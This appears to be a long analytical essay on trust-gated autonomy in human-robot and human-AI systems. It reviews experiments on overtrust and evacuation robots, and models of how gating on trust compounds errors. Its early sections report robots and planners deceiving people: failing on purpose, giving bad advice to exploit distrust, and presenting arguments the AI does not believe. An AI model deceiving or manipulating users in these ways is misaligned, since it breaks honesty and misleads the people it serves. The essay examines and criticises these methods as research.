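One objection to a machine that models a person's trust in order to change it is that it manipulates them. The clearest case is deliberate failure, in which the robot gives the human false evidence that it cannot hold a bottle so that they will handle the glass as the robot's plan requires. The human makes the right choice for a wrong reason, and may go on carrying bottles that the robot could have carried. The simulation cannot measure this harm, because it represents trust as a single number and ends when the table is clear.

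A planner can produce deceptive behavior that nobody asked for. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a robot and a human setting a table, where each would prefer the other to carry the plates. The robot can carry two but brings one, so a trusting human concludes that carrying plates is hard for the robot and fetches the rest. Losey and Sadigh then had ten people balance a simulated pendulum with a robot that sometimes unbalanced it on purpose to get them more involved. People did more of the work, and the pendulum spent less time upright. They also agreed less that the robot was trying to keep the pendulum upright (an average of 3.45 out of 7, compared with 5.60 for a robot that simply helped), although both robots had that goal. The purpose was benign, since too much assistance can be a problem in rehabilitation, but the method depended on misleading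 people.

A small assumption about human behaviour can determine whether a planner deceives. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that searches buildings and advises a human whether to put on protective gear. If the robot assumed that distrustful people ignore its advice, it advised honestly. If it assumed that they do the opposite of what it recommends, it gave bad advice and drove trust down further, because a person who reliably does the opposite is as useful to the robot as one who obeys. Adding a reward for gaining trust mostly corrected this, but it lowered the mission score when trust began low. In one such case, with an accurate robot and people who actually did the opposite, the average score fell from −768 to −833.

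One reply is that the system should disclose what it is doing. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that an assistant is modelling their trust, and they reject using such models to misrepresent the AI's beliefs or manipulate people. Disclosure seems to weaken manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an experiment with a manipulative chatbot, people who saw its tactics flagged changed their beliefs less than people who saw no flags. They also trusted its good intentions less, with an average rating of 3.51 compared with 5.02. That chatbot deserved to lose trust, and disclosing a well-meant intervention might reduce trust less.

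Disclosure also tests whether an intervention still works when people know about it. A forced pause should still work on a doctor who knows that high trust triggered it, because the doctor still has ten seconds to think. A human learns nothing about a robot's ability from a dropped bottle if the robot has announced that it will drop the bottle on purpose. The "thinking" message fails the same test. The experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason did not compare users who knew what triggered the explanations with users who did not, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain if users knew.

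A stricter reply would allow only truthful interventions. The robot could still move the bottles first, since the successes are real, but it couldn't deny a failure. Denial is one of the messages that a robot can give after a failed delivery in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), along with explanations and an apology with a promise. This rule would still allow selective disclosure, which *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out can change someone's decision even when every disclosed fact is true. For example, an assistant might give a distrustful doctor only the reasons for a diagnosis, and a trusting doctor only the reasons against it.

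The simulated assistant's explanations were also less honest than they appeared. Srinivasan and Thomason had GPT-4o write a convincing case for every option, "even if you don't believe" it was correct. The assistant then presented the case for whichever option it had recommended, even when it was wrong. The LLaMA version's explanations were more honest. Its supporting explanations came from the model's own attempts at the question, and it showed a counter-argument only if one of ten attempts had reached the other answer. This version produced similar gains, which suggests that the invented arguments were unnecessary.

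The most persuasive defence of managing trust is that the aim is calibration. Bringing someone's trust closer to the truth about a machine seems different from moving it towards whatever suits the machine's owner. Chen and colleagues describe their planner as calibrating trust in this sense, but it maximises team reward. No single level of trust would be accurate for a robot arm that handles bottles well and glasses badly, so the planner aims for the level that produces the right behaviour next. A system can be said to aim at calibration only if it can determine what level of trust would be correct.

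### What to calibrate towards

A trust reading does not contain that information. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) describes Okamura's test for miscalibrated trust, which compares the human's estimate of the AI's probability of success with the true probability. The true probability has to come from a source other than the trust reading.

Srinivasan and Thomason treated trust below 5 as too low and trust above 8 as too high, whichever assistant the person had. The overconfident assistant was right on 64% of the science questions, slightly less often than users working alone, so a user who rated it 4 out of 10 may have judged it fairly accurately. The explanations still helped that group, perhaps because they gave people something to evaluate. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future systems compare trust with the assistant's actual trustworthiness,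 and note that high trust matters less if the assistant is much more accurate than the user.

A recent working system shows how hard it is to manage trust this way. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that repeatedly subtracts an estimate of its own trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks. Its trustworthiness score started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on MMLU, a general knowledge test that is a poor measure of how well the model can weigh evidence in an employment dispute. The system therefore classed the user as under-trusting at the start of every session, before they had seen an answer. The standard message for that state told them that the system performs well in general and that they could rely on it.

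After that, the machine's score changed only when a hidden observer, who had planted many of the flaws, recorded something going well or badly. In effect, the observer's judgment replaced the missing measure of competence. The users' trust was a poor substitute for that measure, since the estimate of a user's trust did not change in 16 of the 25 cases where the observer lowered the machine's score.

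The measure also has to cover the human, because the expected-cost comparison depends on both the human and the machine. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) therefore proposes calibrating trust to how likely the AI and the user each are to be correct on the case at hand.

Some decisions may have no such measure. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The tool recommends the shorter one, which has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The tool was right about the distance, but that does not settle whether the hiker should have trusted it. They argue that calibrating trust requires a way to judge whether the AI's output is correct and a standard that stays fixed, but that an AI can change the goals and preferences by which its user judges it.

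A robot arm handling a wine glass is an easier case because everyone can see whether the glass broke, so a designer could estimate how often the arm and the operator each succeed. But a system with those estimates could use them directly in the expected-cost comparison, and would need trust only to predict whether the operator will accept the result.

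## How gating on trust can enlarge the errors of miscalibrated trust

Even when no software measures trust, operators tend to check a machine less when they trust it and take over when they don't, as in Muir and Moray's simulated dairy. Trust-gated control reinforces this tendency by giving the machine more work when the operator is checking it least, and less when the operator is already taking work away from it. Both effects are useful when the trust is accurate, but when it is wrong, the same mistake causes harm through both.

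Suppose the robot arm drops one glass in ten, but its operator thinks it never drops anything. The operator looks away more than they should and catches fewer of its slips. If the arm also stops asking for approval because the operator trusts it, it picks up more glasses on its own, so it makes more slips that the operator misses.

An operator who thinks the arm is clumsy will stop it often, and each time they lose a chance to watch it succeed. A trust-gated arm then attempts fewer glasses, so the operator gets evidence that could change their mind even more slowly. A few early interventions could keep a good machine in a small role for a long time.

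### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. A robot gets 10% of its attempts wrong. Its autonomy level, a, is the share of tasks that it attempts, and the human does the rest. An operator with trust t, between 0 and 1, leaves a share t of the robot's attempts alone and takes over the others. They can't tell in advance which attempts will go wrong, so they also miss a share t of the errors. As shares of all tasks:

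tasks the robot completes = a × t

uncaught errors = a × t × 0.10

With fixed autonomy, a is always 0.5. With trust-gated autonomy, a equals t.

| Trust | Uncaught errors, fixed | Uncaught errors, gated | Robot completes, fixed | Robot completes, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 8.1% | 45% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 10% | 4% |

The robot is equally reliable in every row. Raising trust from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the uncaught errors by 1.8 when autonomy is fixed, and by 3.24 (1.8 squared) when autonomy follows trust. At the low end, gating prevents a few errors but leaves the robot almost idle. An operator with trust of 0.2 would need 500 tasks, instead of 200, to see the robot complete 20.

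Excessive trust can correct itself if errors are obvious, though only after more of them occur. With trust at 0.9, the gated robot breaks about eight glasses per hundred tasks instead of four or five, and an operator who hears them break should lose confidence sooner. If the errors are hidden, as a wrong diagnosis may be for months, trust can stay high while they accumulate. Trust that is too low does not correct itself this way, because gating removes the experience that would raise it.

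The example makes strong assumptions: the robot's error rate stays the same however much work it does, the operator steps in at random, and missed errors rise linearly with trust. Real operators won't be so regular, although the doctors advised by Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant did accept more wrong diagnoses when their trust was high.

The most important assumption is that the human never makes a mistake. If the human instead gets 2% of tasks wrong, gating at a trust of 0.9 raises the total error rate, human and robot together, from 5.6% to 8.5%. But if the human gets 15% wrong, gating lowers the total from about 12.8% to 11%, because the robot is then the better performer and high trust correctly gives it more of the work.

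Gating also helps when operators correctly trust good machines more than bad ones. Suppose two arms share the work equally, one failing 10% of the time and the other 80%, and the operator's trust matches their success rates, at 0.9 and 0.2. Compared with fixed autonomy, gating raises the share of tasks that the arms complete from 27.5% to 42.5%, and lowers uncaught errors from about 6.3% to 5.7%. If the operator's trust in the two arms is swapped, gating raises uncaught errors from 18.5% to 32.6%.

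The compounding also disappears if monitoring doesn't fall as trust rises. If an operator always misses half of the robot's errors, the rate of uncaught errors is 2.5% at an autonomy level of 0.5 and 4.5% at 0.9, so it grows only in proportion to the robot's workload. If the operator watches more closely at the higher level and misses only a fifth of the robot's errors, the rate falls to 1.8%. A designer could try to keep monitoring steady by requiring the same spot checks however much the operator trusts the robot.

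### The robot that pointed away from the exit

The harm from gating therefore depends on how often trust is badly wrong. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) provides the best-known evidence that trust can be badly wrong. It used a staged fire to test whether people would follow a robot that had just performed badly.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, mostly college students, who were not told its true purpose. Each followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and, for some volunteers, made it enter the wrong room and circle twice before finding the right one. In the conference room, the volunteers filled in a survey and read a magazine article. Artificial smoke then filled the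 hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit with red LEDs, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in by was marked with exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had watched it guide badly a few minutes earlier. In small exploratory studies of more extreme failures, some people followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. When it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

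Only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot fail. If one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 13 followed it. The experiment makes it unlikely that most people would have refused, but it can't show that a bad performance makes no difference.

Following a robot is also reliance, and reliance can have causes other than trust. The researchers suggested that the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that they also considered whether people knew they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. In contrast to the first of these, *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that a feeling of danger made people more willing to hand responsibility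 to the robot. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The only thing the researchers found that stopped people from following the robot was errors it made during the emergency itself, and some people followed it even then.

The same research group had found something quite different in online experiments. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes how participants had to escape from two virtual mazes and could choose whether to use a robot guide in each. A good guide reached the exit within 30 seconds, while a bad one took a roundabout route lasting 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit. After a single poor performance, self-reported trust was 53% lower, and people who no longer trusted the robot mostly chose not to use it again.

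Later work falls between these two results. Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, put 480 online participants in a simulated office, with about 60 in each of eight conditions. For some participants, the robot first made a mistake, leading them in a figure of eight on the way to a meeting. An alarm then sounded, and everyone had 40 seconds to get out. When the robot led the way and no one else was around, 75% followed it if it had made no mistake and 60% if it had, a difference that could be chance with groups of that size. When a crowd was running the other way, 45% and 12% followed the robot, a difference far too large to be chance. The earlier mistake seems to have mattered most when people had another source of information about where to go.

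Experiments in real buildings confirm that people readily follow robots. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with a robot, which then offered to lead participants to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% of the 112 participants followed. But the conditions compared individuals with groups and different ways of using the robots, so the figure is little evidence of what people do after seeing a robot fail. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports a preregistered comparison of a similar evacuation in virtual reality and in a physical building, which found close agreement in people's choice of exit and their trust in the robot. The virtual setting alone therefore may not explain why people abandoned the bad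 guide in the maze.

*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports that attempts to confirm the group's simulation results in physical experiments have had mixed success overall. Convincing fake emergencies are hard to create, partly because people know they are in an experiment and word spreads quickly on a campus. The claim that people will follow a robot in a fire is well supported, but the evidence that they will do so regardless of its record still comes mainly from the small 2016 experiment.

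### Trust in wrong advice

Evidence that people rely on bad advice from machines is stronger, and it doesn't depend on smoke or alarms. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 people play drone operators. They saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one had been marked. A humanoid robot, either in the room or on a screen, gave its opinion, and the participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could be wrong, but not that its opinions were random.

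When the robot disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but their accuracy after a disagreement fell to 53.8%, close to chance. People who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to switch, which suggests that they were responding to its apparent competence as well as to any social pressure. Participants never learned which answers were right, so they could not tell that the robot was guessing.

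*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared participants who received feedback on a language model's advice with participants who did not. Without feedback, participants did not significantly adjust their reliance to how good the model was. By the last trials, a consistently unhelpful model still changed people's minds 89% of the time when they had started with low confidence in their own answer, and 44% of the time when they had started with high confidence. Reliance fell to about the level expected by chance only among people who had both feedback and high confidence in their own answer.

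Reliance was also high from the start, at 83% on the first trial of one experiment, and showed little sign of growing with use. Most of it must therefore have come from what people already believed about such systems. An assistant that set its autonomy by this kind of trust would have wide freedom to act before its user had seen it do anything, and without feedback it would keep that freedom however badly it performed.

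Telling people more about how a machine works may not solve the problem. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a home healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to believe the robot and assume the person had forgotten or overlooked something, whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency. That assumption is sometimes right, but a family that always assumes the person is mistaken will have trouble noticing when the robot's record is wrong.

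### When trust follows reliability

None of these experiments gave people the experience a skilled operator has. The volunteers in the staged fire had known the robot for only minutes, and the drone operators made 12 decisions without learning the outcome of any. Someone who has worked with the same machine for a year, on many kinds of task, and has seen the result each time is much better placed to judge it.

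The mazes and Muir's early experiments, as Xie and colleagues summarise them, are good evidence that trust responds to performance when people can see it. Robinette and colleagues cite a review of 11 papers in which a robot's performance was the factor most strongly associated with trust. But the correlation was only 0.34, which corresponds to about 12% of the variation in trust, and much of the variation had other sources.

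An experienced operator may know things that the machine's records leave out, such as that the gripper sounds worn or that today's glasses are still wet from the dishwasher. If the operator's trust falls for such a reason, the drop can reveal a problem before the failure rate changes. This is the strongest argument for letting trust affect autonomy, and it applies to any job where the operator gets quick, clear feedback on a large and varied set of tasks.

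A warehouse worker beside a picking arm meets the conditions well, because they can see within seconds whether each item has landed in the right box. So does a machinist who measures every part as it comes off an automatic lathe. Programming meets the conditions only partly, since a test may reveal a crash within a minute while a security flaw goes unnoticed for years. Holbrook and colleagues list decisions that usually fail to meet them, including emergency triage, choosing investments and judging other people's intentions. In each, the outcome is often unknown when someone has to decide. Evacuation fails instead because few people ever practise it with the same robot.

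Even with perfect feedback, an operator needs many trials to judge how often a machine fails when failures are rare. It takes about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be as confident that it is below 0.1%. An operator who watches an arm move 20 glasses a day would need 15 working days for the first and 150 for the second. If only one glass in 20 is wet, reaching the 1% threshold for wet glasses would take 300 working days. Most people will have made up their minds about the arm long before then, as drivers who rely too much on driver assistance may do after many uneventful trips.

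Gating can also undermine the basis for an operator's accurate trust. Suppose the operator has spent a year approving each lift of a plastic tumbler and rightly trusts the arm to do it. If the arm responds to that trust by moving wine glasses without asking, the operator's experience no longer covers what the arm is doing. A software update could have the same effect, even if the arm still lifts only tumblers. In both cases the trust reading would still be high, but the operator's good reasons for trusting the arm would apply to a different task or an older version of the arm.

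## Why trust inferred from behaviour is circular

Most of the examples so far have treated the operator's trust in the system as known. Operators rarely have time to keep rating their trust, so most systems infer it from reliance, by recording whether the operator intervenes, takes over or accepts advice. But reliance has causes other than trust. If the estimate sets the machine's autonomy, it also affects what the operator can do next, and therefore the evidence for the next estimate.

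### How the circle closes

*When To Seek Help* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) describes a system in which each step is visible. A simulated robot collects objects from grocery shelves while a human supervisor watches. For each object, the robot either tries by itself or asks the supervisor to steer its arm with a joystick. If it tries, the supervisor can let it continue or take over. The robot succeeds with 97% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones, which have obstacles in front of them.

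The researchers fitted a model to data from 33 students, treating trust as either high or low. With hard objects, they estimated that supervisors leave the robot alone 94% of the time when their trust is high and 43% when it is low. With easy objects, the figures are 100% and 97%. When the robot asks for help, supervisors always take over, whether their trust is high or low.

The robot therefore learns much about the operator's trust only when it attempts hard objects without help. By these figures, three such attempts without an interruption should raise the odds of high trust about tenfold. Getting as much evidence from easy objects would take 76 of them, and requests for help provide none. But the robot attempts hard objects only when it already puts the probability of high trust above 0.73. Otherwise, it asks for help with every one.

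The robot's estimate of the supervisor's trust starts at 0.82. If the robot fails with a hard object, or the supervisor interrupts, the published update rule lowers the estimate to 0.57 and the robot begins asking for help. Under this rule, each request about a hard object has a 13% chance of turning low trust into high trust. After four requests the estimate reaches 0.75 and the robot tries again, provided it hasn't failed with any easy objects in between. The supervisor's behaviour during those four requests has no effect on the estimate, so the robot is in effect just counting its own requests. The standard error of the 13% figure is 17 percentage points, so requests for help may not raise trust at all.

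A high estimate of trust can also distort the evidence if it leads the machine to go ahead unless stopped, instead of waiting for approval. The operator then doesn't have to do anything to let it continue, so one who isn't paying attention leaves the same record as one who trusts it.

### A busy operator looks like a trusting one

Suppose a robot arm gives a two-second warning before each lift and initially estimates a 50% chance that its operator trusts it. An operator who trusts the arm lets 90% of lifts go ahead. One who distrusts it and is watching lets 40% go ahead. But an operator who is busy on the phone lets 90% go ahead, whether or not they trust the arm.

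The operator now lets a lift go ahead while on the phone. This was equally likely whether or not they trust the arm, so the estimate should not move:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 50%

A model that omits busyness assumes that a distrustful operator would have let the lift go ahead only 40% of the time:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 69%

A better model might not know about the phone call but allow a 50% chance that the operator is busy throughout. The three estimates diverge as the operator continues to do nothing:

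| Lifts without intervention | Model omits busyness | Model allows for busyness | Model knows operator is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 58% | 50% |
| 3 | 92% | 65% | 50% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 67% | 50% |

The middle estimate never rises above 67%, because over a long run of lifts a distrustful operator who was watching would have intervened, but one who was busy might not have.

If the arm drops its warning once the estimate passes 90%, then under the first model the warning stops after three lifts, while the operator is still on the phone. Without the warning, even a watchful operator will be too late to stop some lifts. The model still assumes that a distrustful operator lets only 40% of lifts go ahead, so it counts the ones the operator was too late to stop as further signs of trust.

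Mangalindan and colleagues excluded six of their original 39 participants for behaviour such as not paying attention, constantly checking their phones or failing to follow basic instructions. Excluding them makes sense when fitting a model. But a robot in a real warehouse would have to interpret the behaviour of supervisors like these, and those looking at their phones would probably interrupt it less often.

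### Other causes of reliance

Operators also rely on a machine when they lack confidence in their own ability, or when stepping in takes too much effort. They intervene more when a mistake would have serious consequences, and some approve requests out of habit.

Instructions also affect whether people follow an aid's advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of an imperfect aid. They had learned a navigation rule that favours turning right and passing behind the other ship. In the first of two experiments, they followed the aid's correct advice 82% of the time when it recommended a right turn, but only 61% of the time when it recommended a left turn. Their overall trust in the aid can't explain this difference, because the same students used the same aid.

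Workload can have a similar effect. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 Army aviators four simultaneous computer tasks, with automation available for each. The aviators' questionnaire ratings of trust did not predict how much they used the automation, though a group of 17 is too small to rule out a moderate link. The aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to turn the automation on when their workload was higher. Ranes and colleagues list accepting prompts and not overriding the automation among the recommended behavioural indicators of trust, but in their own experiment such behaviour had no detectable relation to the trust people reported.

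A designer can't subtract a fixed amount for these other causes, because some can either raise or lower reliance. Pharmer and colleagues expected students to rely on the aid more when a problem was harder. In their second experiment, students instead followed it on 81% of the easiest problems and 64% of the hardest, where the aid made more errors.

### How closely trust and reliance go together

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and reliance, which it termed "dependence". The average correlation across people was low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily rely on it more.

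An earlier version of the review appears in Patton's 2023 doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. Patton found 14 articles on the relationship between trust and reliance and calculated a weighted average correlation of 0.15 (the discussion section gives 0.13). At 0.15, trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in reliance. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from six operators of Muir and Moray's simulated dairy, where another comparison gave −0.16. The lowest came from Lee and Moray's 18 operators. The largest sample, of 360 people, gave 0.30 when the automation did less of the work and 0.09 when it did more.

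Patton and Wickens separately examined experiments that varied how reliable the automation was. Higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. So when a machine improves, an estimate of trust based on how much operators depend on it may lag behind the trust they would report.

Reliance can change when reported trust does not. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked 80 online participants whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. Participants answered, saw an automated aid's answer, and could then change their own. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest. Reliance tended to rise in the first group and fall in the second. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the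 difference between them was. Average trust did not change significantly in either group. One possible explanation is that an accurate aid disagrees with people mainly when they are wrong, which is often when they are unsure, so they would switch to its answer more often even if they trusted it no more than before.

The average may be low partly because trust was measured poorly. The studies used many different questionnaires, and noisy ratings weaken any correlation. Pharmer and colleagues found much higher correlations, of 0.45, 0.59 and 0.67, in three groups of students. But these students rated their trust only once, at the end, and may have based the rating partly on how often they remembered following the aid. Even a correlation of 0.67 leaves 55% of the variation in reliance unexplained.

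All these figures seem to conflict with Srinivasan and Thomason's much higher correlations, but Srinivasan and Thomason correlated averages for each trust level. Suppose people rate their trust from 1 to 10, each rating is equally common, and their rate of accepting advice rises in equal steps from 30% at the lowest rating to 60% at the highest. The correlation between the ratings and the average acceptance rates is then 1, but the correlation between the ratings and individual choices is only 0.19, because people at every level sometimes accept advice and sometimes reject it.

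Averaging also hides differences between people. One operator's trust might rise from 4 to 6 while their reliance rises from 60% to 80%, and another's trust might rise from 7 to 9 while their reliance rises from 40% to 60%. Both rely on the machine more as their trust grows, yet the operator with higher trust relies on it less, perhaps because they are more skilled or simply give higher ratings. Trust and reliance can therefore be strongly related within each person but weakly or even negatively related across people.

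Trust-gated control has to estimate one person's trust at one moment, so a smooth curve through averages is not enough to validate a trust model. Mangalindan and colleagues validated theirs with such a curve, showing that its median estimate of high trust rose with students' reported trust. The estimates varied more at middling ratings. No student rated their trust below 3 on a 0-to-10 scale, so the comparison included no reports of strong distrust.

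### Ways to break the circle

The most direct solution is to ask operators from time to time about their trust, because their reports do not depend on whether they had a chance to intervene. In Williams and colleagues' simulated search for survivors, participants pressed a button to report that their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. The simulation paused if they went 45 seconds without a report. Such a pause would be unacceptable in most real emergencies.

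The researchers tested their trust models, which need fewer reports, on a second session with the same people. A single model for everyone had a larger worst-case error than separate models for three clusters of similar people. For two of the clusters, the worst error was even smaller than with models fitted to each individual. Williams and colleagues suggest that the individual models fitted the first session too closely, and that some people responded differently in the second. (A small cluster is also less likely to contain an extreme case.) The model for one cluster, about a third of the participants, predicts slightly lower trust when the robots find survivors faster than usual, so it may not capture how performance affects trust.

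Operators may also stop rating their trust honestly once the ratings control the machine. Someone who wants the arm to ask before it lifts a glass can make it do so by claiming to distrust it. The rating then serves as an autonomy setting, and it would be simpler to let the operator choose that setting directly with a switch.

Eye tracking is less disruptive. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people looked at an automated task less often when they had more trust in the automation's performance. Trust based on how the automation worked or what it was for showed no such link. Patton suggests that visual monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust, but the average correlation Patton found between the two, −0.31, comes from only three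 correlations, two from the same 35 people and one from six people.

Gaze depends on workload as well as trust. Patton describes an experiment in which people with more to do looked at the automated task less, though their trust had not changed. In another, they looked at it less even though their trust had fallen, so an estimate based on gaze would have wrongly shown a rise in trust. Gaze also depends on the autonomy level. *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* reports that people spent 32% of their viewing time on instruments in a semi-automated mode, 7% in an automated mode and less than 1% in manual mode. A system that uses gaze to set the autonomy level will therefore change the gaze it is measuring.

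Measuring heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity requires sensors that may be awkward to wear. Ranes and colleagues left physiological measures out of their study because the suitable ones track arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. An operator may be stressed because they distrust the machine or because of an unrelated danger, such as a fire.

The robot could also occasionally ignore its trust estimate and choose at random whether to ask for help, so that it continues to observe how supervisors respond to unaided attempts. Mangalindan and colleagues randomised help requests while collecting data for their model, with the robot asking for help with 10% of easy objects and 33% of hard ones, but their final system did not.

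The harm from random attempts depends on the task. Under the experiment's scoring, asking for help earns one point, while attempting a hard object when trust is low earns about 0.54 points on average, so each random attempt would lose roughly half a point. That loss is acceptable for groceries, but few people would accept random attempts by a surgical robot. Random attempts also can't show whether a supervisor trusts the robot or is just busy, since either supervisor will leave the robot alone.

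A model can instead include the rival causes. The better model of the robot arm's operator did this, which kept the estimate from rising to 99.9%, but it couldn't determine whether the operator trusted the arm. Determining that requires separate evidence of how busy the operator is, such as slow replies to messages about other work. Each additional cause requires its own measurement and more data to learn its effects. Even with trust as the only hidden cause, Mangalindan and colleagues' 43% figure for low trust has a standard error of 15 percentage points, because there was little data on distrustful supervisors. Srinivasan and Thomason's estimators were also poor at detecting very low and very high trust.

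### When predicting reliance is enough

The circularity matters less if a system only needs to predict what its operator will do. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) distinguishes between reported trust, intention to delegate and actual use of a car's automation, but says a single hidden trust state may be enough if it predicts the relevant choices.

The grocery robot uses trust mainly in this way, to decide when to ask for help. It earns three points for a success, loses four for a failure and gets nothing if the supervisor interrupts. If the supervisor leaves it alone with a hard object, it can expect 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points. Asking for help earns one point, so an attempt is worthwhile only if the supervisor will leave it alone at least 80% of the time. The model predicts that rate when the probability of high trust is about 0.73, so the robot asks for help below that threshold.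 The calculation would work equally well if the hidden state were patience or boredom instead of trust.

In a test with 18 people, this robot achieved a median score of 84, compared with 69 for a robot that never asked for help. This suggests that a rough prediction of interruptions can be useful, although the test did not include a robot that asked for help on a fixed schedule. A prediction also fails when the cause of the behaviour changes. For example, a supervisor who has been leaving the robot alone because of a phone call may start interrupting again when the call ends.

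Predicting reliance does not show who is more competent. The robot's 75% success rate came from the experimenters, not from the supervisors' behaviour. Suppose a second robot succeeds with only 60% of hard objects. Even if the supervisor never interrupts, it can expect 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.2 points, so it should always ask for help. An attentive supervisor might interrupt this robot more often, which would be some evidence that it is worse. But a busy supervisor would leave both robots alone equally often, and only a record of their successes and failures would reveal the difference.

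## Differences between people in how readily they trust machines

Two people can watch a machine succeed and fail at the same tasks and still trust it to very different degrees. Part of the difference comes from propensity to trust, a person's stable tendency to trust machines, which exists before they have any experience of a particular one. A system that sets its autonomy by trust will choose a different level of autonomy for each person, even if it measures their trust perfectly.

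### Three layers of trust

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* summarises a widely used model by Hoff and Bashir that sorts the influences on trust into three types. Dispositional trust is a person's overall tendency to trust, also called propensity. Situational trust depends on the setting and on the person's current state, such as their mood. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system, including what the person heard before using it and what they learn while using it.

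*Trusting Robocop* notes that people's propensity to trust machines has its strongest effect when they have little other information, so it should matter less as they gain experience. But in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people completed 40 trials with an automated system, and both its reliability and their propensity still predicted their trust at the end. The published statistics imply that reliability explained about 25% of the variation in trust that propensity left unexplained, and propensity explained about 9% of what reliability left unexplained.

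Researchers usually measure people's propensity to trust machines with a questionnaire before they use the machine. Ranes and colleagues gave their aviators one with six statements, each rated from 1 to 5. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes other questionnaires that cover complacency about automation and the "perfect automation schema", the expectation that automation works perfectly. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues, 2015) presents a scale for this schema. Its two parts measure high expectations (the belief that automated aids are almost perfectly reliable) and all-or-none thinking (the belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all).

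*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that people who expect machines to be perfect may react more strongly to errors. But the two parts of the scale, high expectations and all-or-none thinking, don't predict trust equally well. In *Trust in the Danger Zone*, participants rated a robot's threat assessments in 24 scenarios. Their trust had a correlation of −0.27 with all-or-none thinking but only −0.07 with high expectations. On a more general trust questionnaire, both correlations were close to zero.

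### Same machine, different trust

Merritt and Ilgen (2008), in *Not All Trust Is Created Equal*, asked 255 students to search X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an automated aid. Students with different personalities formed different impressions of the aid even when its actual characteristics were the same. These impressions explained 52% of the variance in trust beyond what the aid's actual characteristics explained. The students also answered the same six trust questions at different times, and the answers behaved like measures of two different things, a disposition to trust and trust based on experience.

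The 52% reflects more than personality, because impressions also depend on which errors each student happened to notice, and calling an aid competent is close to saying that you trust it. Still, disposition seems to affect how people perceive a machine as well as how they respond to it. According to *Trust in AI Revisited*, Karg, Ritz and Asprion (2025) similarly found that students' propensity to trust shaped how trustworthy ChatGPT seemed to them.

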